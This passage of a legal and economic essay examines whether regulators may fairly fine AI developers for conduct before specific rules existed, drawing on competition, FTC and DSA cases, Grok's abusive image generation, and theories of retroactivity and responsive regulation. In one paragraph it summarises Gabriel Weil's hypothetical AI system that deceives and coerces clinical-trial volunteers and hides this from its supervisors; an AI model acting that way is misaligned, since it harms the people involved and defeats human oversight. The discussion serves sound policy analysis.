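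Together, *Cantoni* and *Schenker* seem harsh, because a company must consult lawyers and is still penalised if they are wrong. The facts of *Schenker* make the result easier to defend. Price-fixing between rivals is perhaps the clearest breach of competition law, and the forwarders knew that they were fixing prices. Their mistake was about an exemption. An AI developer would be in the same position if, for example, it knew that its tool was producing sexual images of children but its lawyers had advised that somebody else was responsible. A developer that skipped a safety test whose value was still disputed has made a different kind of mistake, because it was uncertain whether skipping the test was harmful.

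### Punishing a new kind of breach

The EU went further in June 2017, when the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. The law it applied forbids the "abuse" of a dominant market position but does not mention search rankings. *Google Shopping* (2021), on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, recounts that lawyers argued throughout the seven-year investigation about whether the ban covered such favouritism at all. Critics thought the Commission was getting round the strict conditions under which a dominant company must open its infrastructure to competitors.

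Eben (2018) argued that the Google Shopping fine breached the principle of legal certainty because Google could not reasonably have foreseen the finding against it. Google made much the same argument to the EU's General Court and lost in November 2021. According to Simmons & Simmons' *General Court confirms self-preferencing abuse of Google Shopping*, the judges held that even for a novel abuse, the question was whether the company had acted intentionally or negligently. They found that Google "must have known" that it was undermining equality of opportunity between itself and its competitors. The law firm Clifford Chance (2021) notes that the judges considered the infringement "particularly serious" despite the novelty of the case. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal, which was mostly about whether the conduct was an abuse, in September 2024.

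This is probably the best European authority for fining a company over something that no regulator had punished before. It also shows how much can depend on the meaning of "intentionally". Google plainly meant to promote its own service, and it could see that rivals would lose traffic. But almost every successful business knows that it is hurting its competitors, and competition law exists partly to encourage the rivalry that causes this harm. Knowing the effects of one's conduct is good evidence of fault when those effects are obviously wrongful, as with stolen card numbers, but much weaker evidence when most conduct with those effects is legal.

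The judgment did not make the boundary much clearer for the next company, either. Clifford Chance warned against reading it as a general ban on dominant companies favouring their own products, because it depended heavily on the facts. The penalty therefore only partly clarified the standard for other companies, although defenders of the existing-duties position would usually cite such clarification as a benefit of the first penalty under a standard.

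*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is a more persuasive example because the harm was plainer. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Wyndham had kept card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords, and left out firewalls between its hotels' systems and its corporate network. No regulation specified how hotels should secure their computers. The agency sued under its general power over unfair practices, which Congress has defined as practices that cause or are likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practices' benefits do not outweigh.

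Wyndham asked for the "ascertainable certainty" that had protected General Electric. Judge Ambro, who wrote the *Coinbase* opinion almost ten years later, refused because that stricter test applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation. In *Wyndham* the judges were interpreting the statute themselves, so it was enough that the company could foresee a court finding its conduct unfair. The statute required it to compare the likely harm with the cost of better security. The FTC had also published a security guide in 2007 and brought complaints against other companies over similar failures. After the second attack, Wyndham could hardly have thought its security was adequate.

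The company warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peel on the floor. Ambro replied that a supermarket could hardly expect immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped.

His reasoning suggests that a company can gain more notice as it keeps operating. If criminals used the January model in a serious attack in February, and again in March, the developer would learn more about the risk each time. By May, it would be hard to believe that the developer needed official guidance to think of testing. That would support a fine for its conduct in May, but not in January.

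The judges in the Wyndham case ruled only that the lawsuit could continue, and the company settled in December 2015 without paying a fine. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a small medical laboratory to set up a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not say specifically what the laboratory had to do. A broad term may therefore be clear enough to support a lawsuit but too vague to use in the resulting order.

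### Grok and the Digital Services Act

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the platform X could ask its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children generated and spread on the platform at 23,000 or more. The European Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act. The Act has no rule about undressing tools, but it requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

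X had by then published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One report classified the spread of sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents reported in the press, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

If these facts hold up, they support the existing-duties position very strongly. Images of this kind were already illegal, and the statute named the protection of minors as something platforms had to consider. A company can reasonably say that it didn't know which filter the Commission would consider adequate, but it is much harder to say that it didn't know it had to check for the risk. The same distinction applies to the hacking test. A general duty to assess serious risks gives a developer fairly good notice that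 it must investigate hacking somehow, but much poorer notice that it must use the method a regulator describes in April.

The case is a little weaker for sexualised images of adults. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to do so, and national laws still differed in January 2026. The platform law's reference to gender-based violence partly fills this gap.

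The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published her article, and it had not announced whether X broke the law. Ten months is not long for a case of this size, but the delay makes existing duties less useful as a warning. Other developers have learned that the Commission is interested in image tools, but not what it considers a sufficient risk assessment.

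That same day, the Commission went a step further in another case under the same statute. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission says that Meta had identified the risk and that the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. It suggests measures such as verifying advertisers' identities. Meta can now reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

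Meta's own reports are therefore part of the evidence that it had notice. This recalls Judge Bibas's complaint about Coinbase's questionnaire. If written assessments always counted against the companies that wrote them, a sensible company would leave out its worst risks, or write nothing at all if the law imposed only a duty of care. The Digital Services Act reduces this incentive by making assessments compulsory, so X could be fined for leaving Grok out of its assessment, just as Meta could be fined for listing scams and doing too little about them.

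### The FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using the power it used against Wyndham to examine frontier developers. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September 2026. The agency then sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands. At that point the agency was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law.

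The FTC can act against both deceptive and unfair practices, but the two standards give developers very different amounts of warning. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The developer writes the statement, so it knows exactly what standard it has to meet. If it advertised in January that it tested every model for hacking risks, but hadn't tested this one, it didn't need guidance to know that the advertisement was false. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is interested in comparing the developer's claims with its testing.

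A charge of unfairness would be harder to foresee. *Wyndham* involved stolen payment cards and a measurable loss. Many of the worst risks of frontier models are unlikely to occur, and the victims of an attack may never have used the developer's product. It isn't obvious how a company should have applied a test of substantial injury to consumers to such risks and victims, or how a court would. The argument that existing duties gave enough warning is therefore quite strong for broken safety promises, but weaker for failing to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened. Even if the FTC won a case, it might not obtain a fine, because the law limits what it can obtain for a first breach.

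Critics of broad standards can also cite the investigation as an example of the discretion that worries them. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this. The agency may instead have begun with the company whose documents interested it most. Because so much conduct could be unfair or deceptive, outsiders can learn little from the statute about which explanation is right.

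### Judging with hindsight

Critics also object that a broad standard can be used to condemn almost any decision once something has gone wrong. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants about a city that could pay for a precaution against a rare flood. Of those asked before any flood, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those told that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not having paid. Telling people to guard against hindsight made almost no difference.

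A regulator who reviews the January release in December is in the same position as the second group. The missing test will look like an obvious omission if hackers have since used the model, but the regulator may never investigate if they haven't. Two developers who made the same decision on the same information could therefore be treated very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalties depend on fault.

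One common protection is to compare the developer with its competitors. If most of them ran the test before January, the developer can't easily call the idea unforeseeable. But this doesn't work well when nobody ran it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. His decision made the owner pay for the lost barges and cargo, a loss that someone had to bear. Penalising a developer for following what every competitor considered normal practice would be a bigger step.

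A more promising answer is to penalise developers for failing to look for a danger before penalising them for failing to find it. A regulator can check a developer's records and decisions from January to see whether it assessed the risk of hacking then, and a later attack doesn't change the answer much. The regulator can also check what the developer's staff said at the time. An email from a safety engineer asking for two more weeks of testing is better evidence of warning than an argument about what a reasonable company would have known. Hindsight can still influence officials, because they decide after the event which risks were serious enough to need an assessment, but they have less to reconstruct.

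### Does a later ban mean the conduct was lawful before?

EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the amendment came into force on 27 July and the prohibitions applied from 2 December. X could ask why anyone needed this law if the Digital Services Act already dealt with the problem.

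The amendment gives X's case some support. Its text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), refers to technological and social developments since the AI Act's adoption and to an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". One of its stated purposes is to clarify the scope of companies' obligations. A defence lawyer could fairly argue that those obligations were therefore unclear before the amendment.

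However, the two laws impose different duties on different companies. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to manage the risks of their services. The new ban applies to anyone who puts such an AI system on the European market, including the maker of a small undressing app that no platform law would cover. The amendment is decent evidence that the AI Act did not previously contain this ban, but it is poor evidence about the Digital Services Act. According to the amendment, the prohibited conduct "may also violate other law, including criminal law", and the ban doesn't prevent prosecution under such law.

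Courts have rejected this type of argument before. Wyndham argued that Congress would not have needed its separate data security laws for credit reporting, financial institutions and children's websites if the general ban on unfair practices already covered security. Ambro's court replied that those laws went further than the general ban, for instance by requiring the FTC to write regulations that had previously been optional. Similarly, the EU's Digital Markets Act expressly prohibited the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings in 2022, but in 2024 the Court of Justice still upheld the fine imposed on Google under the older, vaguer law for doing this.

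Because the ban came later, it should still limit what the Commission can fault X for in January. The Council of the European Union's text lists safeguards that a provider might use, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It would be unfair to judge X as if it had received that list a year earlier. A fine for never assessing Grok's risks would rest on a duty that the Digital Services Act stated at the time, but a fine for lacking one particular filter would need much better evidence that X knew, or could easily have found out, that the filter was necessary.

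The new ban also relies partly on a broad standard. It forbids anyone from marketing a system intended to produce these images, which is a plain rule. But for a general image tool like Grok, the ban applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which the text measures partly against the state of the art. Legislators wanted to give companies clarity but still wrote another standard, presumably because a fixed list of filters would soon have been out of date. Anyone who thinks broad standards can never support a penalty would have to object to much of this ban as well.

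## The case for later penalties when law moves slower than technology

Suppose the developer is right that no rule required the hacking test in January and that no older duty gave fair notice of one. Some people would still want the regulator to impose the December fine because of how it would affect the next developer's behaviour. If companies expect no penalty for anything they release before the rules arrive, they have a good reason to release early and test little.

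People who hold this view openly accept retroactive penalties, so they need to show that the prospect of such penalties makes companies more careful.

### Why the law comes late

Law falls behind technology because legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write regulations and are then reluctant to reopen them, and a single court case can outlast the product it concerns. Some new products therefore fall under rules meant for older ones, and others fall under no rules.

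The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Legislators added duties for these models during negotiations, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaching those duties until August 2026, more than a year after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. California took about as long. Its governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later, which took effect in January 2026.

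The sociologist David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why legislators can't simply act sooner. A technology is easiest to change at the beginning, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* says control becomes harder because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology and some groups have an interest in keeping it.

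Later penalties offer a way round this dilemma because they leave the early decision to the developer, so the regulator doesn't have to foresee anything in January. The developer usually knows more about the danger than any official does, because it has the model, the engineers and the test results.

Later penalties can encourage precautions only if somebody could have known about the danger. If researchers had been warning about AI-assisted hacking for years and legislators were merely slow, a developer could have acted on those warnings. If nobody had thought of the danger, a developer facing the threat of a fine would still not have known which precaution to take. The case for later penalties is therefore much stronger when legislators were slow than when nobody knew of the danger.

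### Taking care before a rule exists

Companies constantly make decisions under uncertainty about things such as prices and competitors. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argued that legal change is in many respects another uncertainty of this kind, and that governments generally shouldn't protect companies from it. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) explains why by comparing legal change to floods. If a government compensates everyone whose building floods, people will build too much beside rivers, because somebody else bears part of the loss. Similarly, companies that expect relief whenever a legislature bans a harmful product will invest too much in products that may turn out to be harmful.

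Refusing relief may not be enough. Suppose a product was harmful from the first day and the regulator took two years to notice. If the regulator then only bans future sales, the company faces no penalty for those two years of harm. A company that expects this will ignore any harm it does before the regulator acts. Kaplow therefore thought that full retroactivity could be the efficient policy in such cases. In *Legal Transitions*, Adler credits him with overturning the conventional wisdom on the subject.

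The argument holds only if the harm existed all along. Kaplow contrasts a product that was always hazardous with one that starts to interfere with a technology invented later. In an AI version of the second case, a developer releases a voice-cloning model in January, and banks begin accepting customers' voices as passwords in June. A penalty for the January release would discourage a product that did no such harm at the time. Restricting the model from June would be enough.

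Kaplow's argument only requires the company to estimate the probability that its product is harmful, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to investigate. But he assumes that companies know the government's policy on retroactivity in advance, that the government sticks to it, and that the later rules are good. If a legislature is likely to ban something useful by mistake, fear of the ban will discourage companies from making it. Kaplow thinks the incentives can still do good on average if governments are right more often than wrong.

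Kaplow gives little weight to the complaint that companies relied on the old law. He considers it circular, because companies can expect relief only if governments usually grant it. That is a good answer to a developer that simply assumed the law would never change. But it doesn't adequately address Judge Bibas's objection in *Coinbase* to blaming people for breaking rules they could not foresee, because Kaplow is concerned with incentives and doesn't ask whether anyone was at fault.

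He does share one worry with defenders of the strict position, that officials may single out people they dislike. He accepts that bans on retroactive laws can sometimes help prevent this.

Kaplow's examples of retroactive measures are liability for earlier harm and a tax on it, both of which make a company pay more if it did more damage. A fixed fine for skipping a test may have little to do with the damage. His argument therefore supports charges based on harm more directly than it supports the December fine.

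### Models already on the market

Lawmakers must also decide how a new rule applies to existing products. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), the economist Steven Shavell examines when companies already in business should be exempt from a new standard, a practice known as grandfathering. He gives the example of a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago, and a better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should install the better one, but the old factory would have to pay the full price for a small improvement.

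He works through some numbers. A company already has a device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%. An accident would cost $700,000, and a new device costing $20,000 would reduce the risk to 5%. The new device would prevent 2% of $700,000, or $14,000, in expected harm, so the company should keep the old one. If the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4%, the saving is $27,000 and the company should switch. In symbols, an exemption makes sense as long as

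x*(h) > [p(x₁) − p(x*(h))] × h

Here h is the harm from an accident, x₁ is what the company spent on its old precaution, x*(h) is the cost of the precaution a newcomer should take, and p is the probability of an accident under a given precaution. In words, the new precaution must cost more than the extra harm it would prevent compared with the old one.

This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. Removing a dangerous ability from the January model might require expensive retraining, so Shavell's approach might exempt that model from a new rule about training data. It would not exempt the developer from testing its next model or monitoring its users, since those tasks cost about the same whatever it did in January. The case for an exemption is weaker where no earlier rule existed and the developer took no precaution, because the new precaution brings its full benefit. An exemption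 may still be justified if adapting an existing product costs much more than designing a new one correctly.

Shavell also criticises the American exemption for old power plants, which can last indefinitely even though better technology makes it harder to justify over time. The AI Act avoids this problem by giving providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

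Shavell and Kaplow seem to disagree, since Kaplow thinks companies that expect relief become careless. Shavell replies that this criticism holds under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Where companies must meet a standard, he says, they aren't free to be careless while they wait for the next rule, because the regulator has already told them what to do. But a developer that releases a model before any standard exists is free to be careless, so Shavell's reply doesn't remove Kaplow's worry where the pacing problem is worst.

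Shavell's work also doesn't address whether to fine the developer for what it did in January. A regulator could let the old model stay on the market and still penalise the developer for how it released the model, or it could waive the penalty and order changes.

### What a threatened fine can buy

Suppose a safety test costs a developer €10 million. No rule requires it, but the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a later rule will condemn its omission, with a fine of €50 million. If it skips the test, its expected fine is 30% of €50 million, or €15 million. It saves money by running the test. In symbols, testing is worthwhile for the company if

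c < q × K

where c is the cost of the test, q the probability of a fine for omitting it and K the size of the fine.

Suppose the government promises an amnesty for everything done before the rule. The expected fine falls to zero, and a developer that cares only about money skips the test. Even an uncertain amnesty can have this effect. If the developer thinks an amnesty has a one-third chance of happening, its expected fine falls to €10 million, and it no longer gains anything by testing. On this reasoning, an amnesty leaves the public somewhat less safe unless it brings a comparable benefit, such as early self-reporting.

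The example works because the developer knows which test to run. Suppose instead that there are five possible tests, each costing €10 million. The chance of a later rule is still 30%, but the rule will require only one of the five, and each is equally likely. The chance of a fine for omitting any particular test is now 6%, so the expected fine for each omission is only €3 million. The developer therefore runs none of them. It still faces €15 million in expected fines for releasing the model, but the threat has not made it more careful.

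If the regulator raised the fine above about €167 million, each omission would carry an expected fine of more than €10 million, and the developer would run all five tests. This would cost it €50 million, when the eventual rule, if it came at all, would require only €10 million of testing. Under this much uncertainty, the developer does either no testing or far more than the regulator wanted, depending on the size of the fine.

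Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, studied the general version of this problem, in which a company chooses how much risk to create without knowing exactly where a court will draw the line. If it ends up on the wrong side, it pays for all the harm it is expected to cause. They found that this uncertainty encourages too little care, because the company may escape payment however careless it is, but also too much, because a little more care reduces its chance of having to pay anything.

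To see which effect is stronger, they start from the level of risk that is best for society, x*, and calculate

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L is the expected harm to others, and F is the probability that a court will hold the company liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise as the company takes more risk. A positive result means the company will take too little care, and a negative result means it will take too much.

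For example, suppose a company faces a 40% chance of liability for an expected €20 million of harm. A further precaution would cost €1 million and prevent €1 million of expected harm. If it also reduced the chance of liability by five percentage points, it would save the company about €1.4 million in expected damages, so the company would take more care than society needs. If it reduced the chance by only one point, it would save about €0.6 million, and the company wouldn't take the precaution.

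For a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell derive a simpler formula:

K* = L′(x*) / F′(x*)

The right fine is the extra harm from taking slightly more risk, divided by the resulting increase in the chance of a fine. It should therefore be based on how much a precaution lowers the chance of a fine, because the overall chance can be misleading. In the example with five tests, the overall chance was still 30%, but no single test lowered it by more than six percentage points.

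The economic case therefore also requires some foreseeability. The developer has to know which precautions are likely to count in its favour, although it doesn't have to know that skipping the test is unlawful, as it would under *General Electric*. In the January story, the developer could plausibly have known which precautions were likely to count if hacking was a recognised danger and there was one obvious way to test for it. That is much less plausible if experts were still arguing over five methods.

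The example with five tests still offers some support for later penalties, because the uncertainty gives the developer a reason to want a rule. If it could learn before release which test the rule would require, if any, its expected costs would fall from €15 million to €3 million, a 30% chance of paying for one test. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A developer guaranteed immunity for the period before a rule would lose this reason to ask for one, and might prefer to delay it.

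The threatened €15 million fine might also lead some companies not to release a model. Shavell would not automatically object to that, because he thinks companies engage in too much harmful activity when they don't have to pay for the harm they cause even when they comply with a standard. But the fine is then really a charge for releasing a model, and it would be more honest to call it that and announce it beforehand.

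### Harm too large to pay for

Some of the harm that worries AI researchers would cost more than any developer owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 0.2% risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to others is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. A larger fine would not help, because a bankrupt company couldn't pay it. Insurance would cover only part of the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats damages of about $20 billion as feasible for insurers to cover, either entirely or for the most part.

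In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Weil would add punitive damages equal to the probability multiplied by the harm, or $2 billion, which gives each participant another $20 million.

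The participants would collect this money through private lawsuits, but it would work much like a penalty because it is 200 times their losses and reflects harm that never happened. American law would need major changes to allow it. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer law review article, adds that no precedent exists for calculating punitive damages from harm that did not occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

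Weil would also hold developers strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told the experts advising California on frontier AI that insurance can't replace liability, because without liability it would not make companies bear the costs of their decisions. Weil was still proposing the same three measures in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him.

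Weil's proposal avoids the problem of the five tests because the developer doesn't need to guess which test a future official will demand. It pays for harm and serious risk, so it has a reason to run whichever tests reduce those most. But it can only respond this way if it knows beforehand that it will have to pay. Weil says that "the expectation of liability, not the actual damage awards" must shape companies' decisions, and he wants legislators to set out the liability rules in advance. His argument therefore supports regulating without specifying precautions, but it gives much less support to a regulator that surprises a developer in December.

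Other lawyers doubt that liability can do so much. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article prompted Weil's, regard it as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. By Weil's account, they worry that courts will adapt too slowly and that some developers will proceed carelessly anyway. He replies that legislation can work faster than court decisions, and that an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objects that norms for AI are still too new for existing liability law. He supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules in 2025. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, said this would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's objection about new norms is stronger against negligence, which requires a court to decide what a careful developer would have done, than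 against strict liability, which does not.

The more serious problem is that Weil's plan depends on near misses. If small, revealing accidents are rare, developers will seldom pay for the larger risk. They might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges both problems. He would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

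That is a lot to ask of a jury, which would also have to estimate the risk. An estimate of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce the award to $200 million, and an estimate of 2% would raise it to $20 billion. Weil answers that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, and with less information because no accident has happened yet. But a regulator deciding whether to require a cheap test may reach the same decision at all three probabilities, whereas punitive damages change in proportion to the estimate.

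### Making an example of one company

A fine in December can't make a developer run a test the previous January, so its benefit depends on what other companies conclude from it. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means to others' ends. On that view, a state may not punish an innocent person even if doing so would deter many others from wrongdoing.

A company is not a person in Kant's sense, and fining one is less troubling than imprisoning a scapegoat. But a fine still takes money from shareholders, and the public may blame the company's engineers for wrongdoing. Ordinary punishments also warn other people. Most of us accept this because the offender could have known the rule and chosen to obey it, but a company facing a truly retroactive penalty had no such choice.

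Defenders could answer this objection by proposing that the government announce its policy before the January release. The government might say that it will later judge early releases by what a well-informed developer knew at the time, and that it may impose fines. A developer that went ahead would then knowingly risk a fine. Kaplow's argument already assumes that companies know the policy. But a defender who relies on this answer accepts that developers deserve some notice, and disagrees with the strict position only about how detailed that notice must be.

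If the government announced no rule beforehand, the first company it fines bears the penalty while the others learn the rule from its case. The regulator could make the rule clear without a fine, as *General Electric* shows. But only a few companies build frontier models, and each new model may create a new kind of problem. If the first breach of every kind goes unpunished, developers may rarely be fined. This is probably the best reply to the objection that a fine makes an example of one company, though it is stronger when the developer had recognised the danger than when nobody foresaw it.

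### Distant fines and close competitors

The threat of a later fine is also weaker when a company discounts future costs or would lose sales by delaying a release. If the €50 million fine in the first example would come three years after release, a company that discounts future costs at 15% a year treats the expected €15 million as about €9.9 million today, slightly less than the €10 million cost of the test. It would then save money by skipping the test. If the test also delays the release by two weeks and each week costs €4 million in lost sales, the total cost of testing is €18 million. The fine would then have to exceed about €91 million to change the decision.

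Regulators can't always threaten that much. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €30 million. Regulators may also take longer than three years, as the European Commission did with Google's shopping service. People want later penalties because institutions are slow, but that slowness also makes the penalties less effective.

Competition would matter less if every developer expected the same fine, because each could then run the test without falling behind. But a rival close to bankruptcy has little to lose from a future fine, and one in another country may never be fined. A company may also hope that regulators will drop the case under a new government, as the SEC did with Coinbase.

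Weil accepts that liability alone can't solve the international problem. A treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments would help, but he doubts that it is feasible. He also imagines a case in which Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that causes harm. No court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that harm, so Weil suggests that publishing weights may need direct regulation, which would have to come before the release.

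## The case for sparing past conduct in return for early cooperation

How well a pre-release rule works depends on how much the regulator knows about what the model can do, and developers hold most of that knowledge. People who would spare past conduct argue that fining a developer for an honest past omission will make every developer less forthcoming, and that the lost information matters more than the added deterrence.

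The European Commission's inquiries this autumn show that it relies heavily on companies for information and doesn't keep its own count of safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

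A regulator can only offer to waive a penalty that it might otherwise impose. If nothing required the hacking test in January, the developer faces no penalty and has no reason to share information in return for leniency. If an older duty plainly required the test, the regulator would be giving up a fair penalty. The bargain makes most sense when it is unclear whether the regulator would win a case over the January release.

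### Persuasion before punishment

The best-known argument for starting gently is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. Regulators and academics had long argued over whether companies obey the law only under threat or respond to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that each description fit some companies, and that both often fit the same company at different times.

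Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors in industries such as coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He often saw for-profit nursing homes agree to expensive improvements even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Managers told him they did it because it was the law, or because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. He also met many executives who talked about responsibility but did not act on it.

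Companies that comply only when it serves their interests will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. But a regulator that mostly punishes insults the people who were trying to do the right thing, and they may stop policing themselves. Companies also begin to teach one another how to resist. Punishment takes up resources too, and in the book's example, a very punitive mining inspectorate spends "more time in court than in mines".

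Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid. The regulator mostly uses advice and persuasion, which form the base. Warnings and fines come higher up, and a penalty the company really fears, such as losing its licence, is at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, climbs if the company doesn't respond, and comes back down when it does.

Part of the reasoning comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game. In each round the company can comply or cheat, and the regulator can be cooperative or tough. Scholz recommended tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, retaliates at once, and forgives as soon as the company complies again. A persistent cheat can exploit such a regulator for only one round, and honest companies never have to fight the regulator.

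In the December case, a regulator following tit-for-tat would tell the developer that "appropriate measures" include a hacking test, and ask it to test the model now and hand over the results. If the developer agrees, the regulator doesn't fine it for January. If the developer refuses, or skips the test again before its next release, the regulator fines it.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators could be lenient because they had severe sanctions in reserve, and that the more severe the top sanction was, the less often regulators would need to use it. If a regulator waived the January fine and had no credible fine for next time, they would expect companies to exploit its leniency.

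The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues and may turn to its formal powers, up to recalls and fines, if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

But tit-for-tat is harder to apply to frontier AI than to nursing homes. It requires the regulator to notice when a company cheats, and an inspector can see that a ward is dirty more easily than that a company skipped a test. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, asked what theories like the pyramid offer regulators who struggle to adjust inspections because they can't easily redeploy staff. A regulator with few staff who can evaluate frontier models has a similar difficulty.

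Losing one round may also be unacceptable if it involves a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download. But if the developer still controls the model, a corrective order can deal with the danger without fining the developer for its conduct in January.

The article *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesises that the strategy is also more likely to work when regulators have the institutional capacity to bring the law into line with what the people they regulate think is right. This seems particularly relevant to new rules. Engineers who regard the hacking test as pointless will see a fine as arbitrary, and may respond by doing the minimum. During a period of persuasion, officials can explain the test, and engineers can show them if it is a bad one.

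### The price of a report

Besides persuasion, money can give a company a reason to talk to its regulator. In an economic analysis of self-reporting, where a company tells the regulator about its own possible breach before the regulator finds out, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found that schemes encouraging it save the authorities the expense of detecting those who come forward. Those who report also face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

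Suppose the developer discovers in May that its January release broke the law. The regulator has a 20% chance of finding out on its own, and the fine would be €50 million. Staying silent therefore costs the developer €10 million on average. If the fine for companies that report themselves is €9 million, a developer that cares only about money will report.

The offer hardly weakens deterrence. A developer thinking of breaking the law in January would have expected to lose €10 million without the scheme and €9 million with it. A complete amnesty would also lead the developer to report, but it would remove the incentive to test. The economics of self-reporting therefore supports a discount much more strongly than a complete amnesty.

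A report can also cause trouble that the regulator doesn't control. If it leads to €8 million in lawsuits and other inquiries, the reduced fine has to fall below €2 million. In symbols, the developer reports if

r < p × F − L

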